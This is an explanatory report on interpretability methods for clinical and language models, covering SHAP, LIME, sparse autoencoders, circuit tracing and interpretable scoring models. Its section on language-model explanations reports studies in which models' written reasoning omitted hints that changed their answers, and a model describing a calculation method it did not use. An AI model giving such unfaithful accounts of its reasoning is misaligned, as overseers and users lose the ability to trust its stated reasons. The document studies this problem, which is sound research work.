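| Risk in first model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Risk in second model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For a patient with three visits, both models give a risk of 0.6. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference from the average to the visits, so it reports +0.2 for both models. But a fourth visit would raise the patient's risk to 0.8 in the first model and lower it to 0.4 in the second. The +0.2 is the same for both because it depends on the models' predictions for other patients.

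Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behavior near the patient and any attribution, a flexible enough class of models contains one that has both. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class. No rule for reading the attributions can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule decides whether raising an input would raise the score, its lowest chance of being right among models where the answer is yes and its lowest chance among models where the answer is no add up to at most 1, which a coin flip would achieve.

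The theorem covers every possible model, including bizarre ones that training might never produce, so the team also tested ordinary networks on eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For each data set they trained ten networks, picked 20 test cases, and ran the networks on nearby values to find out whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They then checked how well each method's numbers predicted the two answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

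SHAP correctly divides up the gap between one patient and the average. It was never meant to show whether changing a feature would change the prediction, but people use it for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how well the treatment seemed to work. The drug and blood test in the exclusive-or example also had Shapley values of zero, but deleting either one multiplied the patient's risk by five.

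They advise deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a model responds to an input, one can change that input and run the model again. Suppose the output can never change faster than the inputs do, and one wants to detect a 1% change in output when inputs move by up to 5%. By their formula, five runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting the change for one input, but ten inputs that might act together require about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method is practical for testing a specific suspicion but not for searching all 284 entries and their combinations.

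### Rankings that change with retraining

When two inputs always occur together, as the drug and the test did, two training runs can produce equally accurate models that rely on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a short proof that no ranking that puts one input above the other can be both faithful to each model and unchanged by retraining. A faithful ranking must put the drug first for one model and the test first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of them. The only way to avoid this choice is to call the two inputs tied.

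One study reports unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. When two inputs were interchangeable, their order could flip half the time. The study recommends training at least 25 models, averaging each input's importance across them, and reporting a tie where the difference is too small to trust.

The argument is simple enough to check and looks sound. The 68% figure is less certain because it comes from a preprint, which also misstates Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both. The remedy of averaging over 25 models gives a better guide to which inputs carry information about the disease, but the patient's score came from one model, and the average may not be faithful to that model.

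### Rudin's dilemma

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2018 that better methods won't solve the problem, because a post-hoc explanation of a black box must fail in one of two ways. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an explanation agrees with the model in every case, it could do the model's job, and nobody would need the model.
2. If it disagrees with the model in some cases, it is wrong about those.
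3. People who read the explanation usually can't tell which cases those are.
4. So for decisions that matter, people should use a model they can read in the first place.

The inventors of both methods accept much of this. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the model completely. Lundberg and Lee wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model needs a simpler approximation.

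Jacovi and Goldberg reply that every explanation is an approximation and loses information, so no method will ever be perfectly faithful. In their view, researchers who keep finding counterexamples are proving something already known. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. They also warn against accepting a model's reputation for being readable without testing it.

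All useful summaries leave things out, which is different from getting things wrong. A list of ten entries labeled "these make up 47% of the score" is incomplete but need not mislead anyone. The list that gave an admission and an antipsychotic 0.2 each, however, led a doctor to expect the wrong score after a correction. Rudin's second premise is about errors, so pointing out that summaries are incomplete doesn't answer it.

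Her first premise is weaker, because it holds for an explanation of the whole model but not for an explanation of one prediction. The answers along one patient's path through a large decision tree explain that patient's result exactly, but they can't replace the tree. For a neural network, a counterfactual explanation might be that a patient's score would fall from 0.64 to 0.31 without the admission. Anyone can check this by running the model twice. The explanation can be exactly true even though it describes little of the model.

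An explanation with errors can also be useful when people can check what it suggests in another way. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-back messages. LIME's lists included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects provided a separate check, and the program classified only 57.3% of them correctly. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the held-back messages, at 88.6%, but got 69.0% of the web pages right.

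A doctor with one patient and one explanation has no such check. Rudin's third premise is the important one for that doctor, and grading faithfulness would address it only if someone could attach a trustworthy grade to each explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the development of such grades to others. LIME's measure of fit is a start, but it shows how well the explanation matches the model on altered copies, which may be very different from real patients.

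### Explanations that language models write

A large language model asked whether a patient's file suggests early psychosis can give reasons for its answer. Those reasons are more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that they describe the computation behind the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg gave this warning in 2020 about systems trained on explanations written by people. Such training rewards text that resembles what a person would say, which makes the explanations plausible but not necessarily faithful.

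Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation added afterward, this reasoning can affect the answer, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. The reasoning may still leave out other factors that affected the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the result. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and wrote reasoning in support of A that didn't mention the pattern. Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, and found that they often used a hint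 without acknowledging it.

A hospital could do the same with a referral letter. Suppose the family doctor has written "I suspect schizophrenia" in the letter, and the model predicts a high risk with an explanation that cites only the patient's poor sleep and avoidance of friends. The hospital could delete the doctor's sentence and run the model again. If the predicted risk is now low, the explanation was at best incomplete, and the model was largely repeating the family doctor's opinion.

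A hint test can show that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because reasoning that mentions the hint may still leave out another influence that nobody thought to test. Reasoning that omits the hint may be accurate in other respects. Omissions may also be less of a problem when a model can't reach the answer without writing the steps down, as in a long calculation, because the written steps are then part of the computation.

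*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) offers some more hopeful evidence. Across two tasks, language models with more plausible explanations tended to have more faithful ones. The paper used GPT-4o to rate plausibility and measured faithfulness by activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. It compared only a small number of models, though, and urges caution. A trend across models is also weak evidence about any single explanation. Larger models may give explanations that are more plausible and more faithful overall, even if a given model's most persuasive explanation is one of its least faithful.

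### Shapley values in schizophrenia research

Researchers now routinely use SHAP and LIME with models of schizophrenia. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in schizophrenia*, Srivastava and Srivastava (2026) review 330 studies and describe both methods in work on brain scans, EEG recordings and gait. They note the concern that explanations produced after training may not reflect how a model makes its decisions. They did not formally grade the quality of the studies.

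One example is SPECTRA, a project that recruits patients at a hospital in Naples. Its researchers film patients with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers as they walk. Software finds the position of each joint in every frame, and a neural network uses the movements to tell the two groups apart. SHAP then produces a grid with a row for each joint and a column for each frame. A red square means the joint's position at that moment pushed the model toward its prediction, and a white square means it had little effect.

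Suppose the row for the right wrist is red and its values add up to 0.1. A clinician could then say that SHAP attributes 0.1 of this patient's score to the wrist, compared with the reference cases. But the score would not necessarily have been 0.1 lower if the wrist had moved normally, because the wrist may matter only in combination with the elbow, as the admission did with the antipsychotic. Neighboring joints also move together, so if the network were retrained, SHAP might attribute that contribution to the elbow instead.

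The clinician also could not say that the wrist movement is a sign of schizophrenia. Antipsychotic drugs can cause stiffness and tremor, and the healthy volunteers presumably don't take them. A network that had learned to recognize these side effects could produce the same red row as one that had learned to recognize the illness. Comparing treated patients with patients who have not yet started medication would help separate the two, and no explanation method can replace that comparison.

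A SHAP value of +0.15 for psychiatric visits in records like Deep Patient's would likewise not show whether the model had detected an illness or another doctor's suspicion of one. Recalculating the prediction without the visits would at least show how much it depended on them.

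## Reading a network's internal parts

LIME and SHAP work from outside the model, by altering a record and seeing how the score changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the network's internal parts and try to work out what they do. They are looking for a summary of the computation itself, and they found a good one for at least one small network.

### A network that adds on a circle

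Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network, which has about 226,000 weights, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it got those pairs right and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the others right too, which it could not have done by memorizing answers.

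By studying the weights, the team worked out how the network adds:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for any other.
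4. It does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results with a weight for each, and gives the answer with the highest total.

Subtracting 113 needs no separate step, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the start. One frequency would be enough in principle, but then some wrong answer would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1, and a slight error could put the wrong answer ahead. Using five frequencies widens the gap. If they all count equally, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 5, and its neighbor 38 scores about −2.

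Any correct way of adding gives the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the network to check that it used this one. The weights that encode the input numbers made substantial use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The formula in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

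The team then replaced the values of those 433 units with the values from their formulas, which had no effect on accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's error much larger, while removing everything else cut the error by 70%. These tests are stronger evidence than a good fit, since a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers. They also show that the summary is inexact. It leaves out some clutter that made the real network slightly worse, and 79 hidden units fit their formulas less well.

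### One algorithm or two

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. Step 2 above requires multiplication, which a transformer can do through its attention. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network took the midpoint of the two positions instead.

An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The numbers 2 and 4 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies toward 3 o'clock. On a clock, 8 and 10 also add up to 6, and their midpoint lies toward 9 o'clock, on the same line through the center. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on that line, so the network can identify the sum from the line. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums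 differ. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. One network that Zhong and colleagues tested got 32.8% of sums right when left with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

With one circle left in place, the midpoint formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's output scores, and the formula of Nanda and colleagues explained about 75%. So a researcher who had read only the first study and assumed every adding network works that way would have been wrong about which sums are hard for this one.

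In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They grouped all the hidden units that serve the same circle, studied each group as a whole across hundreds of networks, and found that both designs represent the numbers in equivalent shapes. They argue that both therefore run the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes one abstract description for both. Both sides may be right, because whether two algorithms count as the same depends on how much detail a description has to include. A general account of how networks add can leave out the midpoints, but they are needed to work out where a particular network is likely to fail.

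A network can also look unreadable because researchers are using the wrong mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number work by adding on a circle, as networks trained on addition do. Their method had looked messier because they seemed to use every frequency at once when researchers arranged the numbers by size. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the same as 12 − 7. If researchers arrange the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remain.

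Larger models contain some mechanisms of this kind too. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the model uses the same base-ten circuit as for ordinary sums, although it represents the months in a circle and researchers expected it to add on that circle. This is a reason to expect correct answers to untested sums, as long as the model keeps using the circuit.

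In all these cases, though, researchers could search centuries of mathematics for a match. Anyone searching inside Deep Patient would have to start without knowing what to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is the main tool for that kind of search. Deep Patient's own autoencoders squeeze a long record into fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder takes the numbers inside a network that has already been through training and rewrites them as a longer list that is almost entirely zeros. Suppose a layer produces 384 numbers, written h. A typical version works like this:

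1. An encoder computes 3,072 weighted sums of the 384 numbers.
2. A filter keeps the 16 largest sums and sets the rest to zero. The result is z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc).
3. A decoder turns z back into 384 numbers, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ.

Each of the 3,072 positions is a dictionary item that stands for the pattern the decoder adds to the reconstruction when the item is active. Some versions replace the fixed limit of 16 with a penalty in the loss, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), which pushes small values to zero. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) justifies sparsity on the grounds that a large collection of texts covers a great many concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few.

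The method is meant to undo superposition, and the toy network with three medical features shows how it can succeed or fail. The network's two hidden units hold the values (0.5, 0.87) when a record contains both pregnancy care and a broken bone. A dictionary with an item for each feature can rewrite this as one part pregnancy care and one part broken bone. But a dictionary with an item for "pregnant with a broken bone" reproduces the same values with one active item instead of two. If many patients had both, training might well favor the second dictionary. The reconstruction loss is zero either way, so it can't be used to tell which dictionary matches how the network uses the values.

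The items have no names, so a person or a language model labels each one by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. A label can describe those inputs accurately and still fail to predict whether the item responds to similar ones. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activated an item, then checked whether the item responded to them. Of 1,347 items that scored well on an interpretability test, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges reviewed a sample of the new texts that failed to activate an item and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals. On average, items in larger dictionaries responded to a smaller share of the new texts.

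If the same is true of hospital records, a doctor should be careful with an item labeled "sepsis". When the item is active, the patient's record probably resembles those of patients with sepsis, but the model may have detected signs of sepsis even when the item is inactive.

### A dictionary for patient records

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applied the method to FlatASCEND, a model of the same general kind as Deep Patient with 14.5 million parameters. FlatASCEND reads a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as a diagnosis of sepsis or a high result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. It predicts the next event and when it will happen. The researchers trained a separate dictionary of 3,072 items at each of ten points in the network.

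Items responded to more codes deeper in the network. In a set of outpatient records called INSPECT, 45.7% of the items at the first point responded to a single code, and the average item responded to about three. By layer 6, only 0.5% of items responded to a single code, and the average item responded to 30, or about one in seven of INSPECT's 220 codes. Most layer-6 items had a main theme, with 92.2% drawing more than half of their activity from one category, such as laboratory tests or drugs, but those categories are broad.

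Some items made clinical sense. One responded mainly to high troponin, but also to a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement, and it predicted death better than any other single item. Another responded to three classes of sedative that intensive-care patients on ventilators receive together, so it reflects treatment rather than the illness itself.

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether the rewritten activity still contained what the model knew about a patient's chance of dying. They fitted a simple weighted sum to the items, another to the original 384 numbers, and a third to plain counts of the codes. They had to be careful about timing. The record of a whole hospital stay can include an order for comfort care, which doctors write when a patient is already dying. With whole records from one set of intensive-care units, the items reached an AUC of 0.998 and beat the original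 numbers. The team therefore repeated the test using only events from early in each record:

| Records | Events used | Dictionary items | Original numbers | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU-CRD (intensive care, 208 hospitals) | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care, one hospital) | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT (outpatients) | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

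For eICU-CRD, the dictionary lost almost nothing. For MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, it did worse than counting codes, which needs no neural network. The size of the INSPECT gap is uncertain because the figures rest on only 41 deaths. The layer-6 dictionaries left 10% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and for MIMIC-IV at least, the unexplained part evidently mattered for predicting death.

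The dictionaries were also unstable. When the team trained three on the same layer-6 activity with different random seeds, only 21% of the items had a close match in all three. At the first point, where items stay close to single codes, the share was 42.3%. Unlike the earlier case of retrained models that rely on different inputs, the model here stayed the same and only the description of it changed. Items without a match aren't necessarily wrong, since two dictionaries can divide the same activity in different ways, as with the pregnant patient's broken bone. But a doctor who learned that "item 2187" had driven a prediction might find no such item after someone reran the analysis. Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual items as illustrations.

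Their last experiment resembled the interventions on the adding network. The blood thinner warfarin raises a clotting measure called INR, and FlatASCEND's predictions reflect this. The team weakened or switched off the items that responded to high INR, expecting the predicted link between warfarin and INR to weaken. In three of four versions, the effect was larger than the average effect of switching off randomly chosen items. But one of those three effects went in the wrong direction, and none of the four was clearly outside the range of effects from the random items. A reader would take the items to represent INR, but the experiment did not establish that the model used them to link warfarin to INR.

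A dictionary for Deep Patient would probably have the same problems. A sparse autoencoder trained on the 500 numbers in the patient vector would have 4,000 items at the same ratio. Some would very likely have sensible labels, such as diabetes care or frequent psychiatric visits. But the forests predict from the 500 numbers, not the items, so someone would still have to trace an item's effect through 100 trees for each disease. A simple check would be to rebuild the patient vector from its active items and run the forests on it. If a patient's schizophrenia score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, the items would have missed something important.

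### Building readability in

Some of these problems may come from using a tool designed for text. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tool to data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Each item has a short list of measurements and up to four periods when it is active. For example, an item might stand for low blood pressure in the first six hours. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 labels for plausibility, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. In four of the five models studied, deleting the method's top-ranked entries changed the prediction more than deleting those of rival methods. In the fifth, several rivals did far better.

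The items were also fairly stable. After complete retraining, matched items had an average similarity of 0.724 on a scale where 1 is identical, and they shared 77% of their measurements. These figures aren't comparable to the 21% for FlatASCEND, which is the share of items above 0.7 rather than an average.

However, part of the readability comes from the design. Training rewarded items whose content came mostly from one body system, such as the heart or the kidneys. When the team removed that reward and the time periods, the share of an item's content that came from one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, but the faithfulness scores hardly changed. So the tidiness that clinicians liked reflects the designers' preferences at least as much as the model's organization. The labels had a similar effect. Judges preferred explanations that a language model wrote from the active items to explanations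 based on ordinary attributions, but that preference mostly disappeared without the labels. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model can write a fluent clinical explanation from almost any starting point.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used dictionaries to look for signs of future disease. They extracted 4,285 items from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and tested each against 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years later. Because that made 604,185 combinations, they set a very strict threshold for significance, which 4,463 associations involving 397 items passed. At a second institution, 74.3% of those associations replicated. At a third, which tested only the items from scans and reports, 54.7% did. Most of the clearest findings were already known, such as a link between signs of cirrhosis and later liver cancer.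 But radiologists had not consistently reported nearly half of the high-risk patterns from the scans.

This is close to what Joel Dudley hoped for when he said Deep Patient's reasons might teach doctors about disease. It also avoids the hardest problem with dictionaries, which is establishing whether the model uses an item in the way its label suggests. An item's association with liver cancer can hold up at another hospital either way. The associations may still reflect how hospitals test and code their patients, though Holland and colleagues checked for some of these influences. The result is a list of hypotheses about disease, and explaining an individual patient's score would require separate evidence.

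### Tracing circuits in language models

A dictionary lists what is active inside a model but doesn't show how one item leads to another. In 2025 Anthropic published a method, called attribution graphs, for mapping those connections. The researchers, led by Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, replaced parts of a language model with a more readable substitute built from dictionary items, and calculated how much each active item contributed to later ones and to the next word. They removed weak connections, grouped similar items by hand and checked the result by suppressing items in the original model.

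In one example, the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, headache and high blood pressure, and asked it to suggest one more symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph led from the symptoms to items for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned, and from those items to other signs of preeclampsia. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia items, the model suggested a symptom of a different condition. This is good evidence that the diagnosis was a step in the computation, which the model's written answer alone could not have shown. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* adds that "the" preeclampsia feature is shorthand for several internal patterns with slightly different content, which researchers group because they play roughly the same role.

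In another example, the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, one estimating the size of the total and the other finding the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of the mechanism. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. A hospital record with 284 entries would be harder to analyze, and a busy doctor would need explanations quickly, including for cases where the method fails.

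*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* starts from a network's weights instead of its activity. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues object that a readable substitute computes differently from the original network, which makes it hard to predict how the original will behave on new kinds of input or after someone edits it. Their method splits each table of weights into many simple pieces that must add up to the original weights. Each piece detects one pattern in the incoming numbers and adds one pattern to the outgoing numbers.

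For each input, training looks for the smallest set of pieces that reproduces the model's output. A second procedure then searches for the most damaging way to remove the remaining pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, and the model must still produce the same output. Simpler tests might remove two pieces only together and miss that each affects the output, because their effects cancel out. Researchers applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, traced how it chooses pronouns and closes brackets, and changed its predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

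The paper itself raises the question of whether the short description should be of how the network handles one input or of the whole network. The first is short if it uses few pieces, and the second is short if there are few pieces in total and each is simple. These aims can conflict. For example, having a specialized piece for every kind of patient would make each patient's explanation brief but the full list of pieces very long.

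Other researchers look for the part of a language model's activity that can be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues called this part the "J-space" in July 2026. How much it could help depends on how much of the model's computation passes through it.

### Whether to aim for a full account

Researchers who hope to explain large networks fully can point to steady progress. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) note that sparse autoencoders began as a hypothesis about how networks store features, passed a test on toy models and became a practical tool for large ones. They want to repeat that sequence with ideas from statistical physics, which has methods for discarding fine detail while keeping track of how much it could matter. Dictionaries give some hint of how this might work, since a larger dictionary may split an item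 for "scientist" into items for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues hope to limit the error that comes from ignoring the finer levels, which the compact proofs struggled to do, but so far they have only a research plan. Dario Amodei was more confident in April 2025, when he set Anthropic the goal of being able, by 2027, to detect most problems in a model by examining its insides.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that trying to explain a network through its individual parts is the wrong aim. Large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose overall behavior rarely reduces to a few parts with separate jobs. They doubted that anyone could compress a model terabytes in size into an explanation a person could grasp, and pointed out that years of work and several fashionable methods had produced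 little of practical use. They preferred to study and control broad patterns of activity without explaining how the individual parts produce them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on blocks of cells showed that the complexity argument doesn't rule out a useful summary. The results of attempts to explain networks are a stronger reason to doubt that we can find one. In 2023 a DeepMind team studied how a 70-billion-parameter model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The team's explanation held only partly when the answers were labelled with random letters instead of A to D.

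Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a position between these two. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple classifier at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and it made work on the autoencoders a lower priority. That December the team proposed choosing a concrete problem first, trying the simplest method that might solve it, and measuring success on the problem itself. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work decoding the adding network, led the team.

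Other tests support DeepMind's finding. Peng and colleagues describe one that used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used dictionary items did no better than classifiers that used the model's original activity. They don't find this surprising, because rewriting the activity can't add information to it. In their view, such tests measure how well a dictionary finds a concept that the researcher has already named, which simpler tools do well. Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Glyph's results fit this view, as do those of the FlatASCEND study, in which the dictionary produced some recognizable clinical patterns but predicted deaths poorly.

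Optimists and critics mostly agree about these results but disagree about what they predict. Optimists think the adding network and the preeclampsia graph show that readable structure exists and that better tools will find more of it, while critics think these cases are just the easy ones. More successful examples won't settle this, because both sides accept that some computations are readable. A better test would be to choose prompts or patients at random, write down an explanation for each, and see how often the explanations predict what the model does when the inputs change. The best-known success rate for a large model is a quarter, on prompts the researchers had picked themselves.

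A hospital with a model like Deep Patient could already make some use of these tools. If it suspected that the schizophrenia score depended on how often doctors order tests, it could find the dictionary items that respond to test orders, suppress them and see which patients' scores fell. A large drop would be worth acting on, but a small one would not rule out that dependence, because the relevant activity might be missing from the dictionary or spread over items with other names.

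## Simpler models, and how much accuracy they give up

A hospital wouldn't need to search a network for hidden items if it used a model that people could read from the start. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explanations added afterward must sometimes be wrong, and recommended interpretable models for decisions that matter. Rudin also disputed the usual objection to these models, calling it a myth that they must predict less accurately, particularly when the data come as a table of meaningful inputs.

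### A score on a card and a set of curves

One of Rudin's examples estimates the chance that someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. It adds up points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. Each risk is s(total − 1), where s is the same function that squeezes the totals in Deep Patient's hidden units. The whole model is therefore equivalent to a single hidden unit with five weights, each 1 or −1.

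A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. The same person at 30 would get 1 point and a risk of 50%. A judge can also see that the score ignores how serious the latest crime was, and can allow for that.

A program called RiskSLIM chose both the items and the points. It gives each candidate input a whole number of points from −10 to 10 and looks for the choice that minimizes

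error on past cases + λ × (number of inputs with points other than zero).

The user sets λ, the penalty for each input added to the score. If the error is the share of cases the model gets wrong, a λ of 0.01 means that an extra input has to correct at least one case in a hundred. With only ten candidate inputs and 21 possible point values for each, there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, ways to assign the points. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all and can handle a moderate number of inputs in minutes, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to construct a score by hand.

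Scores like this are crude, since they treat a 25-year-old and a 39-year-old alike. A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability, the left side is its log odds, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that shows how much one input adds or subtracts. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

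In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It then rises slowly until the mid-60s and more steeply after that, passing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.35 at 86, before levelling off in the late 80s. It also jumps slightly at 67, which the team thought might be related to retirement.

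To get a prediction, a doctor reads a value off each curve and adds them all to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. An 86-year-old with that fever, whose other values add nothing, would have a total of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of 30%. For a 40-year-old, the total would be −1.47 and the risk 19%.

The drug and blood test from earlier each raised the score only when the other was missing, and separate curves can't represent that. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of inputs, which they drew as heat maps. Their pneumonia model has 46 inputs and ten pairs, so a doctor can read all of it in 56 graphs.

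Their second model predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days of leaving. Reading its 4,456 terms at one minute per graph would take 74 hours, so the team instead looked at the largest terms for individual patients. For one patient, the top four were the number of inpatient stays ever, in the past year, in the past six months and in the past three months. They added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds of readmission, which together triple the odds. Because these counts overlap, no single graph shows how much frequent admission matters. The graphs would also change if one of the counts were removed and the model retrained.

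Every term in the readmission model still has a plain meaning, and a doctor can check how the terms add up for one patient. But nobody could keep 4,456 curves in mind, so the model as a whole is hardly more readable than a decision tree with 10,000 branches. An additive model is therefore not necessarily interpretable.

### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case that more accurate models tend to be harder to interpret. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", Breiman (2001) contrasted statisticians who assume a simple formula for how nature produces the data with researchers who use whatever predicts best. He sided with the second group. Breiman had helped to invent both decision trees and random forests, and he gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.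 He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better, and advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterward.

His evidence included the share of test cases that each method got wrong:

| Data | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
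| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replied that Breiman had tested poor examples of simple models. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses one question at a time and never revises earlier choices to find the best tree overall. Current programs can find accurate small trees within minutes, even for large data sets. Breiman's other standard example of a simple model was linear regression, which must assume, for example, that each extra year of age has the same effect.

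Breiman had heard a similar objection at the time. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* recounts that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman about a readable scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed it as an exception.

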